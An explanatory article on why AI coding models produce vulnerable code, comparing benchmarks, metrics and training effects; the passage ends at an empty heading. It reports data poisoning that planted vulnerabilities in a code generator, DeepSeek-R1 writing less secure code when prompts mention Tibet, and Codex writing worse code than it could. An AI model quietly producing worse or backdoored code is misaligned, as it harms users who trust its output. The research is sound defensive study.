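# Why language models write insecure code: missing knowledge or knowledge not applied

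## How insecure generated code is measured and what could cause it

Language models that write code turn a description in ordinary language into a program. They are neural networks trained on very large collections of text and source code, and they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. In teams that have adopted such tools, AI now writes roughly half of all committed code, according to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and nearly all of what the models write compiles. A good deal of it also contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Security engineers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness.

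Language models may write insecure code because they lack the relevant security knowledge (the knowledge explanation), or because they have it but ordinary coding requests don't lead them to apply it (the elicitation explanation). The fix depends on which explanation is correct, because a different request may be enough if the model already has the knowledge, but otherwise the knowledge has to be supplied.

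### A greeting, with and without the hole

Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python function that greets a visitor by name on a web page. The obvious answer is one line long:

```python
def greet(name):
    return "<h1>Hello, " + name + "</h1>"
```

For a visitor called Ada, the page shows "Hello, Ada" as a heading. The function pastes the name into the page unchanged, a weakness called cross-site scripting (CWE-79). An attacker can replace the name with JavaScript in a script tag and send a victim a link that contains it. The victim's browser cannot distinguish the attacker's markup from the developer's, so it runs the script, which can then act on the site as the victim.

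The repair is small:

```python
from html import escape

def greet(name):
    return "<h1>Hello, " + escape(name) + "</h1>"
```

Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with harmless codes. An opening angle bracket becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket instead of treating it as the start of a tag. Both versions return the same text for Ada, so a developer who tries the function with a few ordinary names will see no difference. An ordinary test suite won't detect one either.

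### Where the defence can get lost

If a model returns the unsafe version, there are at least four possible points of failure between its training and the finished line of code.

The simplest version of the knowledge explanation is that the model may never have learned to escape text from visitors. Either nothing in its training connected such text with the need to escape it, or the examples it learned from got the rule wrong.

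The model may have learned the rule without connecting it to the task, which is a recognition failure. It can correctly explain cross-site scripting and recommend escaping when asked, but the request for a greeting involves a name and a heading and doesn't look like a security question. Recognition failures belong to the elicitation explanation. A defender of the knowledge explanation could object that knowing a rule includes knowing when it applies. That objection has some merit, but accepting it would mostly change the definition of "knowledge" and have less effect on what a developer should do.

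A model can also recognise the rule and not follow it. It might write a comment saying that the name needs escaping and then join the strings anyway, perhaps because every other function in the file does so. The elicitation explanation covers this case more clearly than it covers a recognition failure, because the model has stated the rule in its comment.

Finally, there is implementation failure, where the model tries to apply the right rule but writes a defence that does not stop the attack. For example, it might delete the word "script" from the name, which does nothing against an image tag that runs code when the image fails to load. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) shows a real program that looks like a case of this. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open model, had to evaluate a mathematical expression typed by a user. It wrote a blocklist of forbidden input and then passed the expression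 to Python's `eval`, which executes whatever code it receives. Implementation failure is the disputed category because it could be either missing knowledge or knowledge not applied. The model may not have known that blocklists are a poor defence here, which would be missing knowledge at a finer grain, or it may have known this and would have said so if asked.

The finished program rarely shows why a model wrote insecure code. The one-line `greet` looks the same whether the model never learned the rule, failed to recognise that it applied, or ignored it without saying so. Telling these causes apart requires evidence of the model's knowledge as well as its code, so the KAUGE study examines knowledge and generation in three layers.

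### Three ways to decide that a program is insecure

All of this depends on being able to tell which programs are insecure. The easiest way is static analysis, where a tool checks the code for known bad patterns without running it. For `greet`, the pattern might be a value from a web request that reaches the page without passing through an escaping function. Static analysis is fast and gives the same result every time, but programmers can write the same mistake in many ways, and a rule covers only some of them.

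*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of insecure code that CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, can miss. The program should redirect visitors only to addresses within example.com. Checking only whether the host name contains "example.com" is insecure, because a.example.com.attack.com contains it too. CodeQL has a rule against this check, and the rule works when the text is written directly in the comparison. If the text is first stored in a variable, CodeQL reports nothing, although the program behaves identically.

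They also present a program that they label secure and that CodeQL flags, as an example of a false alarm. But CodeQL's warning was correct. The program checks whether the last two dot-separated parts of the host name end in "example.com", and attack-example.com passes this check. The mistake is only in an illustration, but their own security tests for the same kind of task include this attack. It shows how easily people who know the subject mislabel code by reading it.

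SPLASH provides better evidence on false alarms. Rahman and colleagues ran four open-source analysers (Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder) on programs whose security they had already tested by attacking them. The analysers reported a weakness of the right type in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. About 37% of the working programs in the study were insecure, so at those rates a flagged program has about a 43% chance of being insecure, only slightly higher than a program picked at random. This is largely because many vulnerabilities are omissions. A missing check, or a password hash without the random salt it needs, leaves nothing in the text for a pattern to match. These tools mostly look for local patterns, so the result may not hold for a commercial analyser that traces data through a program.

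An exploit test instead runs an actual attack against the program. For `greet`, it would pass in a script tag and check whether the tag comes back intact. Any defence that works will pass, however the model wrote it. CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, tests security this way in all of its 119 tasks, which cover 31 CWEs in five programming languages. Each task has a precise description, a function signature, sample inputs and outputs, and separate tests for function and security. Peng and colleagues also wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution to every task. Both must pass the functional tests, and only the secure one may pass the security tests. This shows that the vulnerability is real and that a programmer can avoid it without breaking anything. In the redirect task, the insecure solution accepts any host that ends in "example.com", while the secure one accepts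 only example.com itself or a host that ends in ".example.com", with the leading dot.

The descriptions make clear that a value comes from a user but never hint at security, even through a variable name such as "safe". Some tests check more than the return value. They measure running time to detect attacks that make a program hang, check memory access in languages such as C, or inspect the data after an attempted SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. BaxBench applies exploit tests to whole server applications.

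Running functional and security tests on the same task shows whether a model can write code that is both useful and secure. Researchers used to measure function on one benchmark, usually of algorithmic puzzles, and security on another, so a model could do well on both and still be unable to write such code. It could even get a perfect security score by returning a function that does nothing.

Exploit tests can also misjudge code. They can pass an insecure program because they only try the attacks the tester thought of. They can also fail a program for not meeting a requirement that the prompt never stated, and this error is more relevant to the dispute about causes. In SPLASH, 98% of the tasks on CWE-770, the weakness of using memory or other resources without a limit, test for a limit that the prompt does not state. If the prompt doesn't say how long a name may be, a model's failure to enforce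 the tester's maximum is poor evidence either that it lacks security knowledge or that it has the knowledge and didn't apply it.

A researcher can also ask another language model to judge whether the program is secure. SPLASH used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to judge groups of working programs that each contained at least one secure and one insecure program. Using the judge's findings to pick one program from each group yielded a secure one in 68% of the groups, against 53% for a random pick. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 12% of the secure programs, the judge caught 21% of the insecure ones, while the static analysers caught 18% on the same sample. On the CWE-770 tasks, a smaller model's yes-or-no verdicts rated secure programs as more suspicious than insecure ones. Model judges are also a problem for testing whether models lack security knowledge, because a judge with the same gaps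 as the model that wrote the code will mistake the resulting insecure programs for secure ones.

### Three rates, and a way to fool one of them

Once every program has been tested for both function and security, the results can be summarized by several percentages, and studies differ in which one they report. In a hypothetical set of 100 programs written for the greeting request, 80 pass the functional tests. Of those 80, 48 also resist the exploit test and 32 do not.

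The functional pass rate is the share of all programs that work, here 80%. The joint rate is the share of all programs that both work and resist the attack, here 48 out of 100, or 48%. Papers often write it as secure-pass@1, where the 1 stands for a single attempt. The conditional security rate, or secure@pass1, is the share of working programs that resist the attack, here 48 out of 80, or 60%. The joint rate is the functional rate multiplied by the conditional rate (0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48).

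Some studies do not test whether the programs work and report only the share that contain no flaw. Suppose 15 of the 20 broken programs contain no cross-site scripting flaw, some of them because they never print the name. A study that looks only for flaws would count 63 of the 100 programs as clean and report 63%.

Suppose the developer adds an instruction to validate all input strictly. Some of the new programs reject any name with an apostrophe or an accent, so they fail a functional test that checks whether they greet O'Brien. Only 50 programs still work, and 40 of them resist the attack.

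| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Working and resistant | 48 | 40 |
| Functional pass rate | 80% | 50% |
| Joint rate | 48% | 40% |
| Conditional security rate | 60% | 80% |

The conditional rate rose by 20 points, but the developer ended up with fewer usable, safe programs. This happens whenever the functional rate falls by a larger factor than the conditional rate rises. Here the functional rate fell by a factor of 1.6, while the conditional rate rose by a factor of 1.33.

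The programs in the second batch may be no safer than their counterparts in the first. If the instruction broke 22 of the 32 working insecure programs and 8 of the 48 working secure ones, 10 insecure and 40 secure programs would still work, and the conditional rate would be 80% even though the model had added no defences. A researcher who saw only that rate might conclude that the instruction had made the model apply knowledge it wasn't using before. To support a claim that a method makes a model apply what it knows, researchers therefore need to report the joint rate alongside the conditional rate, or at least the functional rate so that readers can calculate the joint rate.

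### Current figures, and why they disagree

Veracode, which sells code security products including vulnerability scanners, has published measurements of the security of generated code since July 2025. Its July 2026 report gives an average security pass rate of 56% for 11 current models, compared with 55% at the start of the series. The benchmark has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. The weaknesses are SQL injection, insecure cryptography, log injection (in which an attacker plants forged entries in a program's log) and cross-site scripting, which Veracode files under CWE-80, a narrower entry than CWE-79. In each task, the model is given a function with part of its body replaced by a comment and must fill in the missing code. The prompt does not mention security. Veracode then checks the result with its own static analyser.

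Nobody tests whether the code works, so the 56%, like the 63% in the invented example, is neither a joint rate nor a conditional one. The company checked a small subset by hand and reports that code that is safe only because it doesn't work is extremely rare, which is plausible for one-function tasks.

In an update on 29 October 2026, the average rose to 62% across 18 models, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%, according to *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026). Veracode's press release (2026) called the 73% score a record that broke a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 a year earlier. Each task on an 80-task benchmark is worth 1.25 points, so the best score has barely changed in twelve months. The average has risen more, though Vonk points out that part of the increase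 may come from newer and stronger models joining the list.

The breakdown by weakness is more informative than either headline.

| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk could not reconcile this table with the headline figure of 62%, because the four October figures average 50.4%, and a three-point rise in one of four categories cannot raise the total by six points. The July report has the same mismatch. Its 56% is the mean of the 11 models on its leaderboard, but it also gives averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models, which cannot combine to an average of 56%. The breakdowns therefore probably cover the whole series of more than 100 models, including old ones. If so, the newest models have improved on cross-site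 scripting by considerably more than the three points in the table.

Veracode's explanation of why models avoid some weaknesses more often than others suggests a cause that the four failure points leave out. A database query with separate parameters is safer than one built by joining strings, whatever the data, so a model can learn the safe form as a fixed pattern. Veracode argues that to prevent cross-site scripting and log injection, the model has to know which values come from users, and a single function does not show that. If so, the model may know the rule but lack information about the rest of the program.

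The argument only partly holds for `greet`. Escaping the name when it is inserted into the page is safe wherever the name came from, so a model can do it by default without tracing data. Escaping would break any markup the developer wants to keep, but a model that always escaped plain text on output would still avoid much of the problem without information about the rest of the program. Veracode also wrote in July that more training data would not solve this and that cross-site scripting would stay at the bottom until models could reason about where data comes from. Three months later the score went up. According to Vonk, Chris Wysopal of Veracode told TechTarget that the gain does not yet prove that models can trace data. That seems right, because models may have picked up the safe default from newer code, in which case missing information was only part of the problem.

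Another vendor-backed study from July 2026 found much lower scores. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on work by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. The security company Checkmarx funded the work but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Kabanov ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, depending on the model, whereas the previous generation of models had managed only 44% to 61%. Only 24% to 36% of all answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was built around, which implies that somewhere between 25% and 43% of the working answers avoided it. GPT-5.5 scored 68% on Veracode's benchmark in the same month.

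SPLASH, from October 2026, gives conditional figures for a wider range of models. Rahman and colleagues assembled 899 tasks with both functional and security tests: 819 Python tasks from the SecCodePLT benchmark, 64 from CWEval and 16 of their own. Eleven open models, with between 1.5 and 33 billion parameters, wrote six programs for each task. Depending on the model, 24% to 60% of the working programs failed their security tests. For GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, the figure was 21%. Across all runs, 38,774 of 64,137 programs worked, and 14,495 of the working programs were insecure. The functional pass rate was therefore 60%, the conditional security rate 63% and the joint rate 38%.

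Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the open models, with 6% and 8% of their working programs insecure. The authors tested these two on only 80 tasks, the ones from CWEval and their own, and call the results directional. The open models' range of 24% to 60% comes from all 899 tasks, most of them from SecCodePLT, so the figures are not directly comparable. CWEval has also been public since January 2025, so a recent model may have been trained on its tasks. Even so, the gap is large enough that at least part of it is probably real.

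Estimates of the share of a current model's working programs that are open to attack range from 6% to about 75%. They differ partly because Veracode, Kabanov, and Rahman and colleagues each calculate a different kind of rate. The scoring methods also differ, with one study using a static analyser and another running tests. The choice of tasks probably matters most. In SPLASH, the task explains 57% of the variation in whether a program is insecure, and the model that wrote it explains 6%. Veracode's results also depend on the tasks, since its July breakdown would average 85% if it had tested only cryptography and SQL injection, and 14% if it had tested only the other two weaknesses.

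Because the results depend strongly on the task, no single percentage can serve as the rate at which models write insecure code. Comparisons between models or prompts on one fixed set of tasks are more reliable, and most of the useful evidence about causes comes from them. The strong effect of the task is also a clue to the cause. General carelessness about security would lower the scores for every weakness, but these scores are high for some weaknesses and very low for others.

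### The same flaw again and again

Language models choose their tokens at random from a distribution, so an insecure program could in principle be bad luck, and a second attempt at the same request might be secure. SPLASH checked this by comparing each insecure working program with the other programs that the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. In 86% of cases, all the other programs were insecure as well.

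Each open model wrote three programs per task at a temperature of 0.2 and three at 0.8, so a program has at most two siblings. If every working program had the same 37% chance of being insecure, an insecure program's working siblings would all be insecure about 14% of the time if it had two and 37% of the time if it had one. The observed figure of 86% is far higher, although some of the agreement arises because samples at 0.2 tend to be nearly alike. Mixed results were also uncommon when both temperatures were combined. Of the roughly 9,900 combinations of 11 models and 899 tasks, only 1,305 (about 13%) had both a secure and an insecure working program among the six attempts.

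A model's behavior on a given task therefore reflects a stable tendency much more than chance, and asking again will usually produce the same vulnerability. The models' probabilities are also of little use for detecting the flaw. The vulnerable statement was the most uncertain one in the program in only 5% of cases, compared with 9% if statements were ranked at random. If the model had come close to writing secure code, one might expect it to have spread its probability over several continuations at that statement.

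None of this evidence shows which of the two explanations is correct. A model would leave names unescaped every time if it had never learned to escape them, or if it knew the rule but never recognised that it applies to a greeting. The 86% figure does make bad luck a less likely cause.

Rahman and colleagues do take a side. They hold that for capable models the security knowledge is present and stays inactive while the model writes. Their support for this comes from the method that the paper is really about, which they call audit pressure. A model receives a finished program together with an instruction to review it for security and to output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing. It then receives the same program with an instruction to review it for readability and style. The researchers do not let the model write anything. They measure how much probability it gives to copying each token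 of the program under each instruction, and take the difference:

audit pressure of a token = log *p*(token | style review) − log *p*(token | security review)

Audit pressure is high where a security reviewer would have written something else and a style reviewer would have left the code alone. In the program with `eval`, the style review gave 51% to the program's own next token after that word. The security review gave it less than 1%, because it favored a call to a safe parser. The audit pressure there is therefore at least 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 51). In the unsafe `greet`, the pressure would probably appear at `name`, where a security reviewer would have begun to write `escape`. A program's score is the highest total of positive values within any one statement. Among several candidates, the one with the lowest score is kept.

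With a 32-billion-parameter model as the auditor, this method picked a secure program in 74% of the groups that offered a choice, against 54% for a random pick. The experiment in which each model audited its own code is better evidence about causes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B picked a secure program 76% of the time, against 53% for chance, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B did so 74% of the time, against 54%. Under a security instruction, these models distinguished between programs they had written without one, as the elicitation explanation predicts. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, got 50% against 56% for chance, while the large auditor reached 84% on the same programs. The flaws were detectable, so the small model's failure to find them looks much more like missing knowledge.

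There are two reasons for caution. The groups that offered a choice include only cases where the model had already written at least one secure version, so their results were likely to support the view that the ability is there. And when the task was to find the vulnerable statement in a single insecure program, even the 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked it first 41% of the time, against 10% by chance. The labels for that test came from static analysers, though, so it mostly covers flaws visible in the text, such as a call to `eval`, and gives much less evidence about the missing checks.

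## How training and surrounding text shape the code a model writes

The tendency to leave names unescaped probably comes from training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the training text. That text includes articles advising programmers to escape text from visitors, and many functions that don't escape it. Advice about escaping is likely to come next in an article about cross-site scripting, but the likely next line after `def greet(name):` may join strings without escaping the name. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting both correctly, even though the resulting code breaks the rule in the article.

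### A good predictor of bad code

Suppose that 70% of the training snippets that greet a visitor omit escaping and 30% include it. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the choice as a single token. If the model gives the unescaped version a probability *q*, its average loss, the quantity that pretraining tries to minimise, is

loss = −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest when *q*, the probability the model assigns to unescaped code, is 0.7. A model that always escaped would do far worse, because the loss grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. The best predictor therefore reproduces the proportions in its data, and sampling from it produces unescaped code about 70% of the time.

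Coding tools often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes the likeliest version appear even more often. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The unescaped version appears 74% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and nearly 99% of the time at 0.2. At zero, where the tool always takes the likeliest token, every greeting is unsafe, although the model still gives the safe version a probability of 30%. If 70% of the snippets escaped the name instead, nearly all the output would be safe at 0.2. That would fit the high scores for SQL injection and low scores for cross-site scripting in Veracode's tests, but most developers of the tested models don't publish the training data needed to check.

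Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, ran eight older open models on 81 security-sensitive prompts at six temperatures. For every model, the share of outputs that compiled and passed static analysis was higher at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. For CodeGen2 16B, it rose from 36% to 80%. By their count, secure library calls that were rare in the training data appeared in 12.4% of outputs at temperature 0 and 28.7% at temperature 1.

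The size of the effect is doubtful because this measure also counts code that doesn't compile as a failure. For CodeGen2 1B, 196 of the 226 failures across all temperatures were code that didn't compile, so the model probably improved largely because its code compiled more often. Lee and colleagues report that the effect remains when they control for compilation, so its direction is more believable than its measured size.

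The 70/30 split is also probably too even for most tasks, since SPLASH found that repeated attempts usually contain the same vulnerability. The toy example shows only how the elicitation explanation could be true, since a model that had never seen the articles would write the same greeting.

### What a functional reward counts

After pretraining, developers train models further, increasingly by reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model writes programs, a computer runs tests on them, and training makes the programs that scored well more probable. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives the simplest such reward:

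*R*_func = tests passed / tests total

Both versions of `greet` return the same text for Ada, so both get a reward of 1 and training does not favour the safe one. The safe version can even get a lower reward if a test is carelessly written. Python's `escape` replaces the apostrophe in O'Brien with a code that a browser displays as an apostrophe, so a test that compares the returned string with the literal name would mark the safe version wrong. Training on many tests like that would teach a model not to escape.

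SecureCodeRL adds a security term to the reward, making it 0.6 *R*_func + 0.4 *R*_sec, where *R*_sec falls when the static analyser Bandit reports a problem. An unsafe program that passes every test would score less than 1 if Bandit detects the flaw. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit reported no problems for any model, so *R*_sec was always 1 and could not have distinguished safe programs from unsafe ones.

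Researchers could directly test how functional rewards affect security by training one model on functional tests alone and running the same exploit tests before and after. Such measurements are scarce. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they aimed to improve.

Comparisons between finished models are a poor substitute, and their results conflict. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code in 15.0% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 7.7% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and Llama 3 models did worse than the older CodeLlama. But training data and instruction tuning also changed between generations, according to the paper, and it covers only eight models. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that security improved with general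 capability. If functional rewards do erode security, something else in the training of recent models more than offsets the effect. It follows from the formula that a functional reward gives no credit for security, but how much harm this does is an open question.

### Codex and the buggy examples

The text in a prompt can lead a model to write better or worse code without further training. OpenAI studied this with Codex, a version of its GPT-3 model trained further on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) predicted that such a model would continue "confused code with confused code, insecure code with insecure code", even if it could do better.

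The researchers tested the first half of that prediction on 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with functional tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote solutions with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, that usually ran but gave a wrong answer. They then put three solved examples before each problem, either all correct or all buggy, and compared the results with those from a prompt without examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but didn't close the gap.

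A larger model does worse by comparison, plausibly because it is better at predicting what belongs in a file, and the next function in a file full of small mistakes is likely to contain a mistake too.

The paper used this result to define a kind of misalignment. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A and when they want B. The elicitation explanation applies much the same idea to security. A model counts as capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on a small amount of data or a similar technique can get the model to do it, provided the technique brings out an existing ability. That condition is hard to check, because a small amount of fine-tuning could also teach the model something new, and the improved code looks the same either way.

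The evidence that Codex met the definition was incomplete. Its better results after correct examples showed that it could write better code. For the second condition, the researchers assumed, without testing, that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unusual that they simply confused the model, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

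None of those bugs was a vulnerability. In a separate test, Codex models of various sizes had to create encryption keys and settings, and they often chose RSA keys that were too short or an AES mode that cryptographers advise against. The proportion of these choices didn't clearly fall as the models got larger, which the paper interpreted as a sign of an alignment problem. That inference is weak, because the proportion would also stay flat if models of every size lacked the same knowledge.

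Codex is obsolete, but later work found that the surrounding text still matters. *Large language models of code fail at completing code with potential bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied a case closer to ordinary editing, in which the model has to complete an unfinished program that is itself flawed. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten models with and without an instruction to write insecure code, using 700 completions per condition. About 4% to 5% of the completions were vulnerable without the instruction, and about 87% to 92% were vulnerable with it. Models with and without instruction tuning gave similar results. An explicit instruction has a much stronger effect than a few bad examples, so this experiment tests obedience more than imitation. It does show that a model's output under one prompt is a poor guide to what the same parameters could produce under another.

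### DeepSeek-R1 and irrelevant words

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of how DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes code when the prompt includes details unrelated to the code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The researchers paired each task with 121 versions of a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. One version said that the model was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet. They ran every combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model, and used the downloaded model to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app.

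Another language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator also scored 85 of the responses, and the scoring model's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

With no added words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet, 27.2% were vulnerable. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. In one example, the model wrote a secure program when asked for code to process PayPal payments. When the prompt added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, the model put secret values directly in the code and read the user's data unsafely. It also wrote invalid PHP, so the extra words may lower the quality of the code in general. CrowdStrike reports no functional tests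 that would show whether they do.

The headline comparison is also fairly noisy. Each version of the prompt got 250 responses. If the baseline got the same number and the responses are independent, the 8.2-point gap is a little over two standard errors, and with 121 versions a few gaps of that size would occur by chance. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant, but doesn't name its test or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Chance is a less likely explanation because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, had effects in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

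CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate these names with bad behaviour in general. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad and unintended effects. The published tests don't check this explanation against others. Doing so would require access to DeepSeek's training process or a similar model trained without the political material.

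Whatever the cause, adding "Tibet" to a prompt cannot delete a security rule from a model's parameters. If the effect is real, DeepSeek-R1 could have written some of those programs securely and didn't, which fits the elicitation explanation. This reasoning applies only to the additional 8 percentage points, and missing knowledge could still explain the 19% of programs that were vulnerable without any trigger.

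### Is insecure training data the root cause?

Many papers attribute insecure generated code to training data without testing that explanation. Lee and colleagues write that the "root cause lies in training data quality", and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, says the problem starts with pretraining data. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, cite earlier work in naming insecure open-source code and deliberate poisoning as the two main factors.

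Other papers infer the cause from the generated code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that nine models made broadly the same errors in about 331,000 C programs, and says that such errors reflect the training data. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models consistently omit a check on the size of a memory request, and suggests that they learned this from C code on the internet, most of which also omits it. Explicit instructions to include the check had no measurable effect, which the paper takes as further evidence for this explanation. But the instructions would also fail if a model didn't know how to write the check. The training-data hypothesis predicts shared errors, but vague tasks that invite the same shortcut could also produce them.

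To test whether insecure training data makes models write insecure code, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same, which few have done. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023) made 20 training examples vulnerable, 2.9% of a small dataset. When requests contained the targeted pattern, up to about 41% of the generated code was then vulnerable, compared with none before. A little bad data can therefore have a large effect if someone aims it at a particular kind of request, but the insecure code in ordinary repositories is less neatly targeted.

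In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), the best controlled study of ordinary code, Improta, Tufano and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on 4.4 million Python functions from public repositories. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same set without the 5% of functions in which the static analyser Semgrep had found a problem and another 1% with syntax errors. Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep found a problem in 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The two copies did about equally well on HumanEval (51% and 50%).

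Most of those problems have nothing to do with security. The published percentages make it possible to work out roughly how many do:

| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | All problems | Security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 62,715 | about 5,150 |
| Fine-tuned on all functions | 73,251 | about 5,030 |
| Fine-tuned on the cleaned set | 22,466 | about 2,760 |

Cleaning the data reduced problems overall by 69% but security problems by only 45%. The smaller reduction is still large, and it bears on the dispute over causes in a way that Improta and colleagues don't discuss. The cleaned set is a subset of the full one, so the first copy had seen every secure example that the second saw. The second copy wrote fewer flagged programs because the bad examples were gone, as the toy example predicts when the 70% shrinks. A defender of the knowledge explanation could reply that the bad examples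 had taught the first copy a wrong rule. The experiment can't exclude that, but it makes a simple lack of secure examples a poor explanation for the difference.

Improta and colleagues used the same analyser, Semgrep, to choose which functions to remove and to score the results, so the second copy may partly have learned to avoid what Semgrep detects. They checked 400 of its reports by hand and agreed with nearly 98%, but this doesn't show how many vulnerabilities Semgrep misses. In their own example, one copy hashed the ID of a vehicle listing with the old function MD5 and the other used SHA-256, but whether MD5 is a vulnerability there depends on what the hash is for.

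A second filtering study adds little evidence. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one copy of a small model, CodeT5, on about 110,000 functions and another on the same set without the functions Bandit had flagged. They tested five prompts and call the evidence weak, since the copies differed in security on only one, a database query for which neither produced working code.

Both filtering studies started from models already pretrained on other code, and neither study filtered that code. They show that insecure examples in fine-tuning data can make a small model's code worse, but no one has shown by filtering that such examples are the root cause of vulnerabilities in code from large current models. Even if they were, that wouldn't settle whether models lack security knowledge or fail to apply it, because bad data can teach a model a wrong rule or just make it less likely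 to apply a rule it knows.

How training presents insecure code also matters. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), part of the training taught the model to make insecure programs less probable. Leaving out that part lowered security by 5.1% for one model and 10.6% for another. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which includes experiments with fine-tuning on insecure code, reports that asking for an unwanted trait during training can suppress it later, when the prompt no longer asks for it. Filtering every vulnerable program out of the training data would also remove the examples that both methods use.

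## What models answer about security compared with what they write

The obvious way to choose between the two explanations is to ask a model about a security rule and then check whether its code follows it. For `greet`, the question could be whether a program should escape a visitor's name before putting it on a web page. If the model answers incorrectly and leaves the name unescaped, it probably never learned the rule. If it answers correctly but still leaves the name unescaped, it had at least some of the relevant knowledge and didn't use it.

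Comparing a model's answers about security with the code it writes works only under two conditions, both harder to meet than they look: the question and the program must concern the same rule, and the question can't give much more help than the coding request does.

### A quiz of 6,382 questions

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a large scale in *SoK*. Their framework, KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation), has a secure-coding quiz, a set of programming tasks, and a third layer for finding the reasons when the results of the two differ. They use "actuation" to mean putting a rule into code.

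The quiz has 6,382 questions based on 456 rules. Of these rules, 218 come from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, 157 from the CERT coding standard for C, and 81 from the CERT standard for C++. A language model used each rule to write questions with fixed answers, and a second model removed the defective ones. The questions test what a rule states, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it, or whether it matters in a given situation. In one question, a web service returns another user's profile without a permission check, and the model being tested must choose whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check.

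The quiz tested four systems. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is an open model from Alibaba, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini is a small coding model from OpenAI. SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are versions of the Qwen model with extra security training. SafeCoder uses the method from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, and PurpCodeRL uses reinforcement learning. The four systems averaged 94% to 97% on the OWASP rules, 87% to 91% on CERT C and 86% to 89% on CERT C++. On both CERT standards, every system scored lowest on the questions about why breaking a rule is dangerous. The security training made no visible difference to knowledge. SafeCoder scored within a point of the original Qwen, and PurpCodeRL scored slightly lower on OWASP.

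These scores are about as high as the quiz allows. A model wrote the official answers, and a human annotator who checked 100 of them agreed with 93, so an expert would lose several points unless they made the same mistakes as that model. The quiz can show that a model knows a good deal about security, but it can hardly rank models that all score near the top. Pure guessing would score around 40% overall, because five of the nine question formats offer only two answers. That estimate assumes the multiple-choice formats have four options, like the older language tests they are modelled on.

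### What the same models wrote

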